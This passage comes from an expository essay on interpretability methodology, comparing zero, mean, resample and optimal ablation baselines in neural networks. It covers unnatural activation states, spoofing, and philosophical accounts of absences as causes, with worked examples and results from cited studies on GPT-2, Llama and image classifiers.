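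*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares three ways of handling zeros. The first samples from all of a feature's values, including zeros. The second leaves zeros unchanged and replaces positive values only with other positive values. The third does the same but draws from similar positions in the text. The second and third never turn a feature off, so they test whether an active feature's strength matters rather than the effect of its absence.

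The choice of rule can strongly affect which features seem important. For one type of autoencoder on GPT-2, the study's "sharing" measure was 4.0% among the top 50 features under the first rule, 83.0% under the second and 87.0% under the third. It was 46.6% among all features. The first rule must therefore have selected a largely different group from the other two. For another type of autoencoder, the top-50 figures were 77.5%, 85.0% and 89.0%, so the rule mattered much less.

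### Combinations that never occur

Each value that resampling inserts has occurred before, but perhaps never alongside the rest of the network's current activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a layer has two activations, and every natural state is a point within distance $r$ of some center. If we measure from the center, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states, since each lies exactly on the edge. Now take the first activation from one and the second from the other. The result is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the center is

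$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

Resample ablation can combine values that are each ordinary but that no input produces together. Grant and colleagues prove that replacing coordinates can produce such combinations for nearly every shape the natural states might form. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of ordinary values is natural.

How often this happens depends on how the states are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the disc, a little under 10% of independent draws land outside it. Mean ablation never leaves the disc in this case, because setting the first activation to its average moves the point to the center line. But if the natural states lie only on the edge, mean ablation takes $(r, 0)$ to the center, which no input produces. Redwood Research is therefore right that other baselines create unnatural states, but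 resampling can too.

Grant and colleagues also looked for unnatural states in real experiments that used three common ways of changing activations: adding the average difference between two groups, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values along learned directions. In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from one another. They stress that this does not make the conclusions of such experiments wrong, because some of these differences, which they call divergences, are harmless.

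A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later calculations. In the circle example with $r = 1$, if later layers use only the first activation, the unnatural state $(1, 1)$ has the same consequences as the natural state $(1, 0)$. If later layers use only a number's sign, an unnatural size makes no difference.

A divergence is pernicious if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$ from the two activations $x$ and $y$. Within the disc, $x + y$ is at most about 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0, but at $(1, 1)$ it outputs 0.5. If this changes the model's answer, the answer does depend on the activation the researcher replaced, but we learn nothing from the change about how the network normally reaches its answers.

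The output may look right even when something is wrong. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if at least one of three neurons is active. Natural inputs in class A activate one of the first two neurons, and those in class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a state from class B makes the network choose class A, as intended. But for one of the two class B states, the network does so through the third neuron, which no natural input activates.

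The harm may also not appear until the context changes. In Grant and colleagues' extension of this network, the same altered state produces class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, and a new class, C, when it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, that number must exceed 1 to produce class C. Testing the intervention in only a few contexts might miss the harm.

A divergence does no harm if we claim only that some change to an activation would alter the output, since that claim holds whichever pathway carries the change. But the pathway matters if we claim that the feature caused the output the network actually gave, because we usually make that claim to explain how the network produced that output.

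Researchers who replace several activations at once can avoid some impossible combinations by taking all the values from the same input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compares this with drawing a separate input for each head. If two heads always write the same number, either 1 or −1, their sum is always 2 or −2. Separate draws give a sum of 0 half the time, which never happens naturally, whereas a shared draw keeps the two numbers equal. Redwood Research points out that separate draws can make a model perform better than it should, because they reduce the variance of such sums, and that variance may have been harmful noise.

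Even when all the replacement activations come from the same input, they can still conflict with the activations that the researcher did not replace. Paired inputs make this less likely because the two texts are nearly identical. But if we swap only the activation that records which name is repeated, other parts of the network may still represent the original name, and the model then processes a combination of activations that neither text would produce.

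## How much measured effects change with the baseline

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much the measured damage from ablating an activation differs between zero, mean and resample ablation. Suppose a model's output is a single number, the activation $a(x)$ plus other terms that ablation doesn't change. We measure the damage as the squared difference between the original and ablated outputs, averaged over inputs. As before, $a(x) = m + d(x)$, where $m$ is the average activation and $d(x)$ is the deviation from it, with variance $\sigma^2$.

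Replacing the activation with a constant $b$ changes the output by $a(x) - b$, so the damage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - b)^2\big] = (m - b)^2 + 2(m - b)\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \mathbb{E}[d^2] = (m - b)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the deviations average to zero. Zero ablation sets $b = 0$ and does damage $\sigma^2 + m^2$. Mean ablation sets $b = m$ and does damage $\sigma^2$. In resample ablation the replacement is $m + d(x')$ for an independent input $x'$, so the output changes by $d(x) - d(x')$ and the damage is

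$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(x) - d(x'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[d(x)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(x)\,d(x')] + \mathbb{E}[d(x')^2] = 2\sigma^2.$$

Here the middle term is zero because the two inputs are independent. Four activations from earlier examples give these results:

| Activation | $m$ | $\sigma^2$ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on every input | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 or 5, equally often | 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
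| 10 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| −2 or 2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation in every row, although the two methods have the same average effect on the output. Because the factor is always two, mean and resample ablation rank the four activations in the same order. Zero ablation puts the constant activation first, whereas the other two methods put it last, and it reverses the order of the second and fourth rows.

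The extra damage from resampling is easiest to see on a single input. When the activation in the second row is 2, mean ablation leaves it unchanged and does no damage. Resampling replaces it with 0, 1, 2 or 5, and the average squared change is 3.5. The activation already equals its mean on this input, so all of the damage comes from the values the researcher put in.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson describe the same problem for networks in general. Ablation deletes information about the input that later layers would have used, but it also inserts a value that those layers process like any other. Li and Janson call the harm from this inserted value "spoofing". The value may make the model treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with what the rest of the network has computed, so that the model processes the input in a way it never processed any input in training.

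Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that has only two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the first label a probability of 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$. Li and Janson measure damage by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the damage would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If we instead process $x$ with the component's value from $x'$, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the damage is infinite.

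Both values in this example are ordinary, so spoofing can occur without putting a network into an unnatural state. The harmless divergences described by Grant and colleagues show that a network can also be in an unnatural state without any spoofing. Li and Janson also doubt that researchers can avoid unnatural states. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one neuron nearly always produces a combination of values that no input would produce.

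*Shannon observables* (2025) proves that every replacement that is independent of the input and the target deletes the same amount of information about the target. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this condition, so any difference in the damage they do must come from how later layers respond to what each one inserts.

However, this measure of lost information counts only what the other parts don't also carry. If the rest of a layer nearly determines each neuron's value, removing one neuron loses almost no information, and someone could retrain the later layers to work without it. But the later layers of an actual network are fixed, and they may read that information only from the removed neuron. For interpretability, deletion therefore has to mean losing information in the form this network uses, and the size of that loss is harder to define.

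### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson try to isolate deletion by choosing the replacement that does the least damage. For a constant $b$, let

$$g(b) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, b),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\big],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant $a^*$ that makes $g$ as small as possible. Because the comparison is with the intact model and not with the right answers, a change that happens to make the model more accurate still counts as damage.

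No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. To prove this, let $B$ be any such replacement, either fixed or random. Independence means that learning $B = b$ tells us nothing about which input the model is processing, so the expected damage for that value is $g(b)$. The overall damage is therefore the average of $g(B)$ over the possible values of $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[g(B)\big] \geq g(a^*).$$

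The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it.

In the case we worked by hand, $g(b) = \sigma^2 + (m - b)^2$, so the optimal constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds more generally when the output is linear in the activation, the loss is squared error, and the weight on the activation is independent of the activation's value. Resampling averages $g$ over all the activation's values, which does $\sigma^2$ more damage than the mean does, and zero ablation does $m^2$ more.

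The mean can be a poor choice when later layers are nonlinear. The network in the earlier example computes the absolute value of an activation that is always −2 or 2. Mean ablation causes damage of 4, while resampling causes none. Either −2 or 2 is an optimal constant, since both leave the output at 2 on every input.

Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical because only it measures the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component. They argue that if two methods both remove all of a component's information about the input and one does more damage, removal alone can't explain the extra damage. They attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. Optimal ablation can still involve some spoofing, because a component that always conveys precise information may have no value that means "unknown".

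The proof covers only replacements that are independent of the input. A replacement that retains some information about the input can do less damage, as one of Li and Janson's experiments shows. They gave GPT-2-XL prompts such as one asking for the city of the Eiffel Tower, and the model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding random noise to the words that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing those words' representations with an optimized constant lowered it to 8.7%. The constant did more damage because noise leaves part of the original information in place.

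The method of removing the subject also changed which parts of the model seemed to matter. Each test restored the original outputs of five neighboring attention layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% when the constant was used to remove the subject. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

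### Results on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six replacements on Wang and colleagues' task, in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. To find the optimal constants, they started from the mean and adjusted it step by step to reduce the damage. They also used values from paired prompts with the names changed, and the average over such prompts. In this table, a share of 25% would mean that optimal ablation did a quarter as much damage as the method in that row.

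| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

In Li and Janson's 2024 study of a small model released in 2019, zero ablation of the median component did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Resampling did nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. These exact ratios may not hold for current models. Li and Janson also did not zero the first position, so their zero-ablation figures exclude the damage from doing so. That position holds the same padding token in every prompt, and attention heads may read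 it when nothing else is relevant.

The results only partly match the hand calculation. It correctly predicts that resampling should do about twice the damage of mean ablation, since 33.0% is 1.9 times 17.7%, although the ratio between the average damages is only 1.4. But it also implies that the mean is the optimal constant, whereas in GPT-2 small a different constant removed two thirds of mean ablation's damage for the median component. The later layers' response to these components must therefore be far from the simple linear one.

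Li and Janson take the high correlation between optimal ablation and paired prompts as evidence that both mostly measure deletion, but they also argue that paired prompts can spoof the model, which weakens that evidence. The correlation shows that the two methods rank components in a similar order, but not that the order is right. Damage from optimal ablation was 88.9% of the damage from paired prompts for the median component, but only about 12% on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap. These components presumably carry names, since a paired prompt inserts a wrong name there, while the constant used in optimal ablation inserts no particular name.

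### Whether the least harmful value is the absent one

Optimal ablation measures what Li and Janson set out to measure, but this may not be what would have happened if the component had been absent. Suppose the gardener gives the flowers more water on hot days than on cool ones, and we compare this with a sprinkler that gives the same amount every day, set to whatever amount suits the flowers best. The difference would show how much it helps to adjust to the weather, but not what would have happened if the gardener had stayed away, because then nobody would have watered the flowers.

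The constant that does the least damage can also be a poor representation of a feature's absence. Take again the feature that is at 10 on 1% of inputs and at 0 on the rest, and suppose that the model's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$. The output averages 0.05, which is the constant output with the smallest mean squared error, and the feature has to be set to 5.05 to produce it. This gives a slightly smaller error than setting the feature to 0 (0.2475 against 0.25). But the feature never takes the value 5.05, which is about halfway to fully active, so 0 is the better choice for finding out what the model does without the feature.

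The definition doesn't work for a single output. If the task consists of one prompt, the constant that does the least damage is the value the component already has, so the damage is zero and every component would count as unimportant. A researcher can avoid this by finding the constant over many prompts and inserting it on one of them, but the result then depends on the other prompts, as it does with the mean. Unlike the mean, the constant also depends on the loss.

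None of this is an objection to using optimal ablation to measure importance. Li and Janson say that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, and they defend their measure partly by its usefulness. If the optimal constant does almost no damage, we have good evidence that the model can perform the task without the information the component computes about the input, but we can't infer that the component had no effect. For example, a component that adds 100 on every input has zero effect under optimal ablation, even if the model would fail without the 100.

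A network could in principle learn a value that means absence. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a part isn't working. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in such a network. But retraining a model with dropout produces a different model from the one the researcher set out to study. Dropout also encourages a network to spread the same work over many parts, which makes each part seem less important.

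### Newer comparisons

More recent studies have often found closer agreement between baselines, at least when they measure which parts matter rather than exactly how much. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested factual recall on 500 pairs of prompts. The MLP block in the first layer ranked highest whether the study replaced activations with values from the other prompt, zeros or their means. For the two groups it examined most closely, swapping in values from the other prompt had a larger effect than deletion with either zero or the mean, but the size of the difference depended on which kind of deletion it used.

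The choice of baseline made little difference for the five math heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the similar drops on word problems, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a drop of 60.2 points on plain arithmetic with zero ablation and 55.4 with mean ablation. Scores on general language tests fell by 1.0 point under both. Zero ablation may have done slightly more harm because it was also used to choose the heads. Ablating five random heads lowered word-problem scores by about 6 points, so the choice of heads mattered far more than the choice of baseline.

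*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the comparison on a larger scale, with five models and six tasks. For each task, the researchers collected the components that most often ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance. They ablated each set, once with zeros and once with averages over altered prompts, and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Across the 180 combinations of model, ablated set and test task, the drops in accuracy under the two baselines correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers estimated importance.

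The 0.97 figure probably overstates how well the baselines would agree about single components. Under one way of estimating importance, the sets for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. The top 10% of such a model's 234 components is about 23, so a set of that size would include most of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would ruin almost any model whatever replaced them, and accuracy can't fall much below chance, so the baselines would give similar results.

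The neuron results depend more on the baseline. The study compares the accuracy lost by ablating a task's set of neurons with the accuracy lost by ablating a random set, as a fraction of the original accuracy. For neurons chosen by one of the two methods, this measure averaged 0.50 with zero ablation and 0.45 with mean ablation, but in one Llama model it fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Mean ablation also made neuron sets look more specific to their tasks. For neurons chosen by the other method, zero-ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than zero-ablating another task's set, and with mean ablation the difference was 36.1 points. The study's conclusions hold under both baselines, but the effect sizes differ noticeably.

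Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the baselines in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by using them to find the connections that a model uses for a task. They estimated the effect of replacing each connection, kept the connections with the largest effects, and set the others to their values on paired prompts. Their score measures how far the reduced model's behavior is from the full model's, so zero is best. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 when they estimated the effects with paired prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The scores differed much less in Qwen-2.5, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

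Mueller and colleagues point out that paired prompts had an advantage because the final test also used them. They also trained one model to have a known set of important connections, which allows a test that doesn't favor any baseline. In that test the order reversed, though the differences were small. On a scale where 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and paired prompts 0.73. This was not a full test of Li and Janson's method, because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by finding the optimal constants separately instead of adjusting them together with the choice of connections.

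### Replacing one part or many

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, provides the most direct recent comparison of all three baselines, using individual predictions. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and used its weights and activations to identify the components behind each prediction. Replacing them with zeros changed the predicted token in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Keeping those components and replacing everything else preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

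Oskin explains the high figure for zeros by noting that most contributions from the model's components lower the predicted token's score, while a smaller set of components outweighs them. Setting everything outside the chosen set to zero removes this opposition, so the token can score higher than in the intact model. Nur'aini and colleagues found something similar when they used zeros to repeat their study of sentiment in Llama models. In the 3B model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labeled "near-zero" preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, although removing those heads did much less harm than removing the heads they had selected as important. They suggest that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

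The calculation by hand also shows why the number of replaced parts matters. Suppose the output is the sum of $N$ activations, each with average $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that their deviations are independent. The sum has average $Nm$ and variance $N\sigma^2$, so the damage from replacing all of them is

$$\text{zero: } N\sigma^2 + N^2m^2, \qquad \text{mean: } N\sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2N\sigma^2,$$

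if the researcher draws each resampled value separately. With $m = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, zeroing one activation does damage of 1.01, compared with 1 for mean ablation, a difference that nobody would notice. Zeroing a thousand of them does damage of 11,000, compared with 1,000. The constant parts add up while the deviations partly cancel. If the averages have different signs, they partly cancel too, and the gap is smaller.

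When later layers are linear, zeroing a single component does $1 + m^2/\sigma^2$ times as much damage as replacing it with its mean, where $m$ is the mean of its activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The choice of baseline matters little when $m$ is small compared with $\sigma$, as in the models where Kryvosheieva and colleagues found almost identical results. It matters a great deal for massive activations, which are large and nearly constant. When later layers are not linear, the size of the mean is not enough to determine how much the choice matters, so a researcher has to try more than one baseline.

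Two baselines can give similar averages but disagree about particular outputs. In Oskin's removal test, 81% of predictions changed with zeros and 74% with means, but these totals don't show how many predictions changed with both. If every prediction that changed with means also changed with zeros, the baselines would disagree about only 7% of predictions. If 26% changed only with zeros and 19% only with means, they would disagree about 45%. Someone who wants to know whether certain components caused one prediction needs the results for that prediction.

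Ahmad and colleagues use a scale that puts an activation's value on one input at 1 and its value on the other at −1. On this scale, the same replacement can be a mild change for one pair of inputs and an extreme one for another. Suppose an activation's overall average is 100, and its values on the two inputs are 104 and 96. The average is at the midpoint of the scale, while zero is at −25. If the values are instead 101 and 99, the average is still at the midpoint, but zero is at −100. If they are 104 and 102, even the average is at −3, so mean ablation moves the activation from 104 to well past 102.

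## Which absences count as causes under each baseline

Replacing an activation with the value it already has changes nothing. If the activation on input $x$ equals the baseline, so that $A(x) = b$, the ablated network does the same arithmetic as the intact one, and

$$E_b(x) = \mathcal{M}(x) - \mathcal{M}_A(x, b) = \mathcal{M}(x) - \mathcal{M}_A(x, A(x)) = \mathcal{M}(x) - \mathcal{M}(x) = 0.$$

The proof assumes only that the same calculation always gives the same output, so it holds for any network, and for whole components as well as single features.

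If causation is simple counterfactual dependence, a state that equals its baseline can never be a cause. If a feature is absent when its activation is zero, then under zero ablation an absent feature is always at its baseline, so its absence can't cause anything. Under mean ablation, its absence can be a cause if the feature's mean isn't zero, but an activation equal to the mean can't be. Under resample ablation, whether an absence counts as a cause depends on the activation drawn, and a draw equal to the actual value shows no effect.

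### A feature that inhibits an output

Suppose a feature's activation $f$ is 0 on half of the inputs in the reference distribution and 2 on the rest, and a later neuron computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2f).$$

The feature inhibits the neuron, since $z$ is 3 when the feature is absent and 0 when it is present. On the input we want to explain, $f = 0$ and $z = 3$. Did the feature's absence cause $z$ to be above zero?

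Zero ablation replaces 0 with 0, so $z$ stays at 3 and the absence of $f$ does not count as a cause of $z$ being above zero. Mean ablation sets $f$ to 1, which lowers $z$ to 1. Under this baseline the absence raised $z$ by 2, but $z$ would have been above zero anyway, so the absence still does not count as a cause. Resample ablation sets $f$ to 0 or 2 with equal probability, so $z$ is either 3 or 0, and the absence counts as a cause in half of the draws. The average of $z$ over the draws is 1.5, so someone who saw only the average might conclude that $z$ would have stayed above zero.

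Under mean ablation, whether a feature's absence counts as a cause also depends on how common the feature is. If a share $p$ of the reference inputs contain it, its mean is $2p$ and mean ablation gives $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 4p)$, which is zero once $p$ reaches three quarters. So the feature's absence on this input counts as the cause of $z$ being above zero if the feature is present on 80% of the reference inputs, but not if it is present on 70%.

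Zero ablation detects the inhibition on inputs where the feature is active. When $f = 2$ and $z = 0$, zeroing the feature raises $z$ to 3, which shows that the feature was keeping the neuron off. A researcher who ablates the feature on many inputs will therefore find that it affects the neuron. But on the input where $f = 0$, zeroing the feature changes nothing, just as it would for a feature with no connection to the neuron.

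A feature that is always present gives the opposite pattern. Suppose $g$ is 4 on every input, and a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g - 3)$, which is 1. Zero ablation reduces the output to 0, so the presence of $g$ counts as the cause of the positive output. Mean and resample ablation both replace 4 with 4, which leaves the output at 1, so under them the presence of $g$ does not count as the cause.

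| Baseline | $z$ when $f = 0$ (actual value 3) | Did the absence of $f$ cause $z > 0$? | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g - 3)$ when $g = 4$ (actual value 1) | Did the presence of $g$ cause the output to be above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Mean | 1 | No | 1 | No |
| Resample | 3 or 0 | In half of the draws | 1 | No |

Mean ablation can count both the presence and the absence of a feature as causes of the same output. Let $f$ again be 0 or 2, and let later neurons compute $|f - 1|$, which is 1 either way. Setting $f$ to its mean of 1 changes this to 0, so whichever state the feature is in, present or absent, seems to cause the output of 1. The philosopher Sartorio rejects this combination. She holds that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused that outcome too. Gallow generalizes this principle and derives it from his own theory. Zero and resample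 ablation both find no effect here, whichever value $f$ has. That seems right, since the output is the same in both of the feature's states.

### Absences that explain without causing

One option is to accept the first row of the table. Beebee holds that absences never cause anything, because causation is a relation between events and an absence is not an event. Her example is Flora, who usually waters her neighbor's orchids but stops, and the orchids die. According to Beebee, Flora's failure did not cause their death, but it is still true that they died because she failed to water them. Beebee relies on Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Here we learn that the history included no watering by Flora, and that the orchids would have survived if it had.

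The same distinction applies to the neuron. The constant 3 produces the output, since $z$ would be 0 without it, and the absence of $f$ explains why nothing cancelled that constant. A researcher who agrees with Beebee can therefore use zero ablation to find causes and still accept that absences help explain the output.

Zero ablation can't show a researcher which absences explain the output, because it gives a result of zero for all of them. According to Beebee, the explanation depends on what would have happened if the missing event had occurred, so the researcher has to turn the feature on to find out.

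Zero ablation also fits Beebee's view less well than it seems to. Halpern and Hitchcock represented the view that omissions are never causes by ranking absences as more normal than positive events. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that people who hold this view would accept the ranking, because many absences are abnormal. For example, it is abnormal for a living person not to breathe. Similarly, the absence of the feature that is always at 4 would be very unusual, but zero ablation uses that absence as its baseline.

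### An absence in the middle of a chain

Zero ablation can reveal the role of an absence indirectly if some active part of the network is responsible for it. Gallow gives an example of double prevention called Jewel Heist. James breaks into a museum to steal some jewels. An alarm would have stopped him, but Dalton disabled the security system the night before. Let $D$ be 1 if Dalton disables the system, $A$ be 1 if the alarm goes off and $J$ be 1 if James steals the jewels. Then

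$$D = 1, \qquad A = \lnot D, \qquad J = \lnot A.$$

A network can compute the same thing with an alarm neuron, $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - D)$, and a theft neuron, $J = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$, where $D$ is 1 if Dalton acts. When $D = 1$, $A$ is 0 and $J$ is 1. Zeroing $A$ has no effect because it is already 0, but zeroing $D$ raises $A$ to 1 and lowers $J$ to 0, so Dalton's action caused the theft.

To check that $D$ affects $J$ by keeping the alarm silent, we can set $D$ to 0 while holding $A$ at its actual value of 0. $J$ then stays at 1, so $D$'s whole effect on $J$ depends on the change in $A$. Ablating $D$ both with and without this restriction shows that the alarm's silence mattered, which ablating the alarm itself did not reveal.

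This method fails when no active part is keeping the feature at zero. If a feature for French is off because the text contains no French, there may be no upstream part whose removal would turn it on. Presumably, many absent features are off for this kind of reason.

Gallow's theory gives a more general account of when a chain like Dalton's amounts to causation. He writes $(v, v^*)_V$ for a variable $V$ having the value $v$ rather than $v^*$, and calls this a consequence. It is a deviant consequence if $v^*$ is more default than $v$, and otherwise a default one. "The alarm was silent rather than ringing" is therefore a default consequence, and "James stole the jewels rather than not" is a deviant one. To trace a causal process, we start with the candidate cause and a contrast value, and follow these rules:

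1. We can add a consequence for a variable if changing its inputs to their contrast values, while leaving its other inputs as they actually are, would change the variable.
2. We must work downstream in order, deciding whether to include a variable's inputs before we consider the variable itself.
3. If the process already includes several of a variable's inputs, we must change them all together.
4. We must include every deviant consequence that the other rules allow, but may leave out default ones.
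5. Once we include a default consequence, we must include everything that follows from it until the branches come together again in a single consequence.

If we can trace a process from one state to another in this way, and it has no unnecessary parts, the first state caused the second. In Jewel Heist, the process is

$$(1, 0)_D \rightarrow (0, 1)_A \rightarrow (1, 0)_J.$$

We could leave out the alarm's silence, since it is a default consequence, but then we could not reach the theft, because the alarm is its only input. If we include the silence, we must follow everything that comes from it. Only the theft does, so the process is complete and Dalton's action caused the theft.

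The option of leaving out default consequences matters when there is a backup. In Gallow's variation on the story, an accomplice called Brynn would have cut the museum's power if Dalton had not disabled the system. Let $B$ be 1 if Brynn cuts the power. The equations for Brynn and the alarm are

$$B = \lnot D, \qquad A = \lnot D \land \lnot B,$$

where $\land$ means "and". If Dalton does nothing, Brynn acts, the alarm stays silent and James still gets the jewels. Zeroing $D$ in a network with this structure has no effect on $J$, so even the indirect method finds nothing.

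Gallow's rules still count Dalton as a cause. Brynn's inaction is a default consequence of what Dalton did, so we can leave it out. We then hold $B$ at 0 when we ask how the alarm depends on Dalton, and trace the same process as before. A researcher can do the equivalent by zeroing $D$ while holding $B$ at its actual value, which makes the alarm go off and $J$ fall to 0. We could not do this in the tornado story, because the destruction of the house is a deviant consequence that we have to include.

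The alarm's silence can itself be a cause under these rules, because we can trace a process from $(0, 1)_A$ directly to the theft. In Gallow's theory, counterfactual dependence on a state is enough for causation, whether or not the state is a default. We use the distinction between default and deviant states to decide which consequences we may leave out, not to choose the value we compare the candidate cause with. Zero ablation does use the default as the comparison value, so it can test whether the alarm's ringing made a difference, but not whether its silence did.

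### Neurons that respond to missing concepts

Absences of this kind seem to be common in image classifiers. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define what it means for a neuron to encode the absence of a concept, such as a dog's snout. Let $[x, C = 1]$ be an image $x$ that contains the concept, and $[x, C = 0]$ be the same image without it. A neuron $f_j$ encodes the concept's absence in the context of that image if

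$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0]).$$

Adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues compare the actual image with one that has the concept added, whereas zero ablation takes something away.

They also show how to build such a neuron. It needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation for the concept to reduce. This source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. For example, the neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2f)$ has a negative weight of $-2$ and a constant of 3.

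Standard methods for explaining classifiers can miss these neurons. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative connection to one that responded to green. They applied Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each part of an image contributed to an output. The method highlighted the red and blue pixels but did not show that the missing green pixel mattered.

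Integrated Gradients scores each input value by multiplying its difference from a baseline by the average rate at which the output changes on the way from the baseline to that value. Hesse and colleagues used a baseline of zero. An image without green pixels has a value of zero for green everywhere, so those values don't differ from the baseline and their scores are zero.

Hesse and colleagues change two standard methods to find encoded absences. They score an output on images from other classes, where the missing concept may be present and can receive a negative score. They also look for the images that activate a neuron least, instead of those that activate it most. In the green-pixel network, both changes showed that green inhibits the "no green pixel" output and that red pixels inhibit the other output, even though red pixels carry no information about the right answer.

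The main experiment used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a square of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The square came either from a random image or from the parts of images that activated the channel most or least. This table gives the average activations:

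| Classifier | No square | Random square | Least activating square | Most activating square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random squares are an important control because any square covers part of the picture and adds unnatural edges. They had little effect in VGG19 and ResNet-50, while the least activating squares removed most of the activation. The effect in ViT-B/16 was smaller but in the same direction.

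Hesse and colleagues also tried squares chosen by Mu and Andreas's earlier method, which describes some neurons with logical expressions such as "not water". These squares lowered activations no more than random ones did. The method checks whether a neuron is active where a concept is missing, but a neuron can be active there even if the concept doesn't inhibit it.

The least activating squares had a significantly different effect from random ones for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. A neuron with even one negative weight will usually have some input that lowers its activation, so the definition is easy to satisfy and these high shares are not very surprising. The size of the drop is better evidence that the networks actually use absences.

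The clearest examples of what these absences do come from similar classes. In ResNet-50, parts of Leonberger pictures inhibited a channel that helped identify Border Collies, another breed of dog. This could help the network distinguish the two breeds when part of the dog is hidden. Hesse and colleagues found similar patterns in several channels, but they picked the examples by hand, and some channels also responded negatively to unrelated things.

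To test whether absences affect ResNet-50's answers, the researchers took images it classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted the eight squares that activated that channel least around the border. The answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random squares. But a square from a picture of a Leonberger also adds evidence for "Leonberger", so the original answer may have depended only slightly on the absence. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random squares. So most of the original effect came from adding evidence for other classes. The remaining effect is small but supports their claim, especially since they chose the squares using only one channel.

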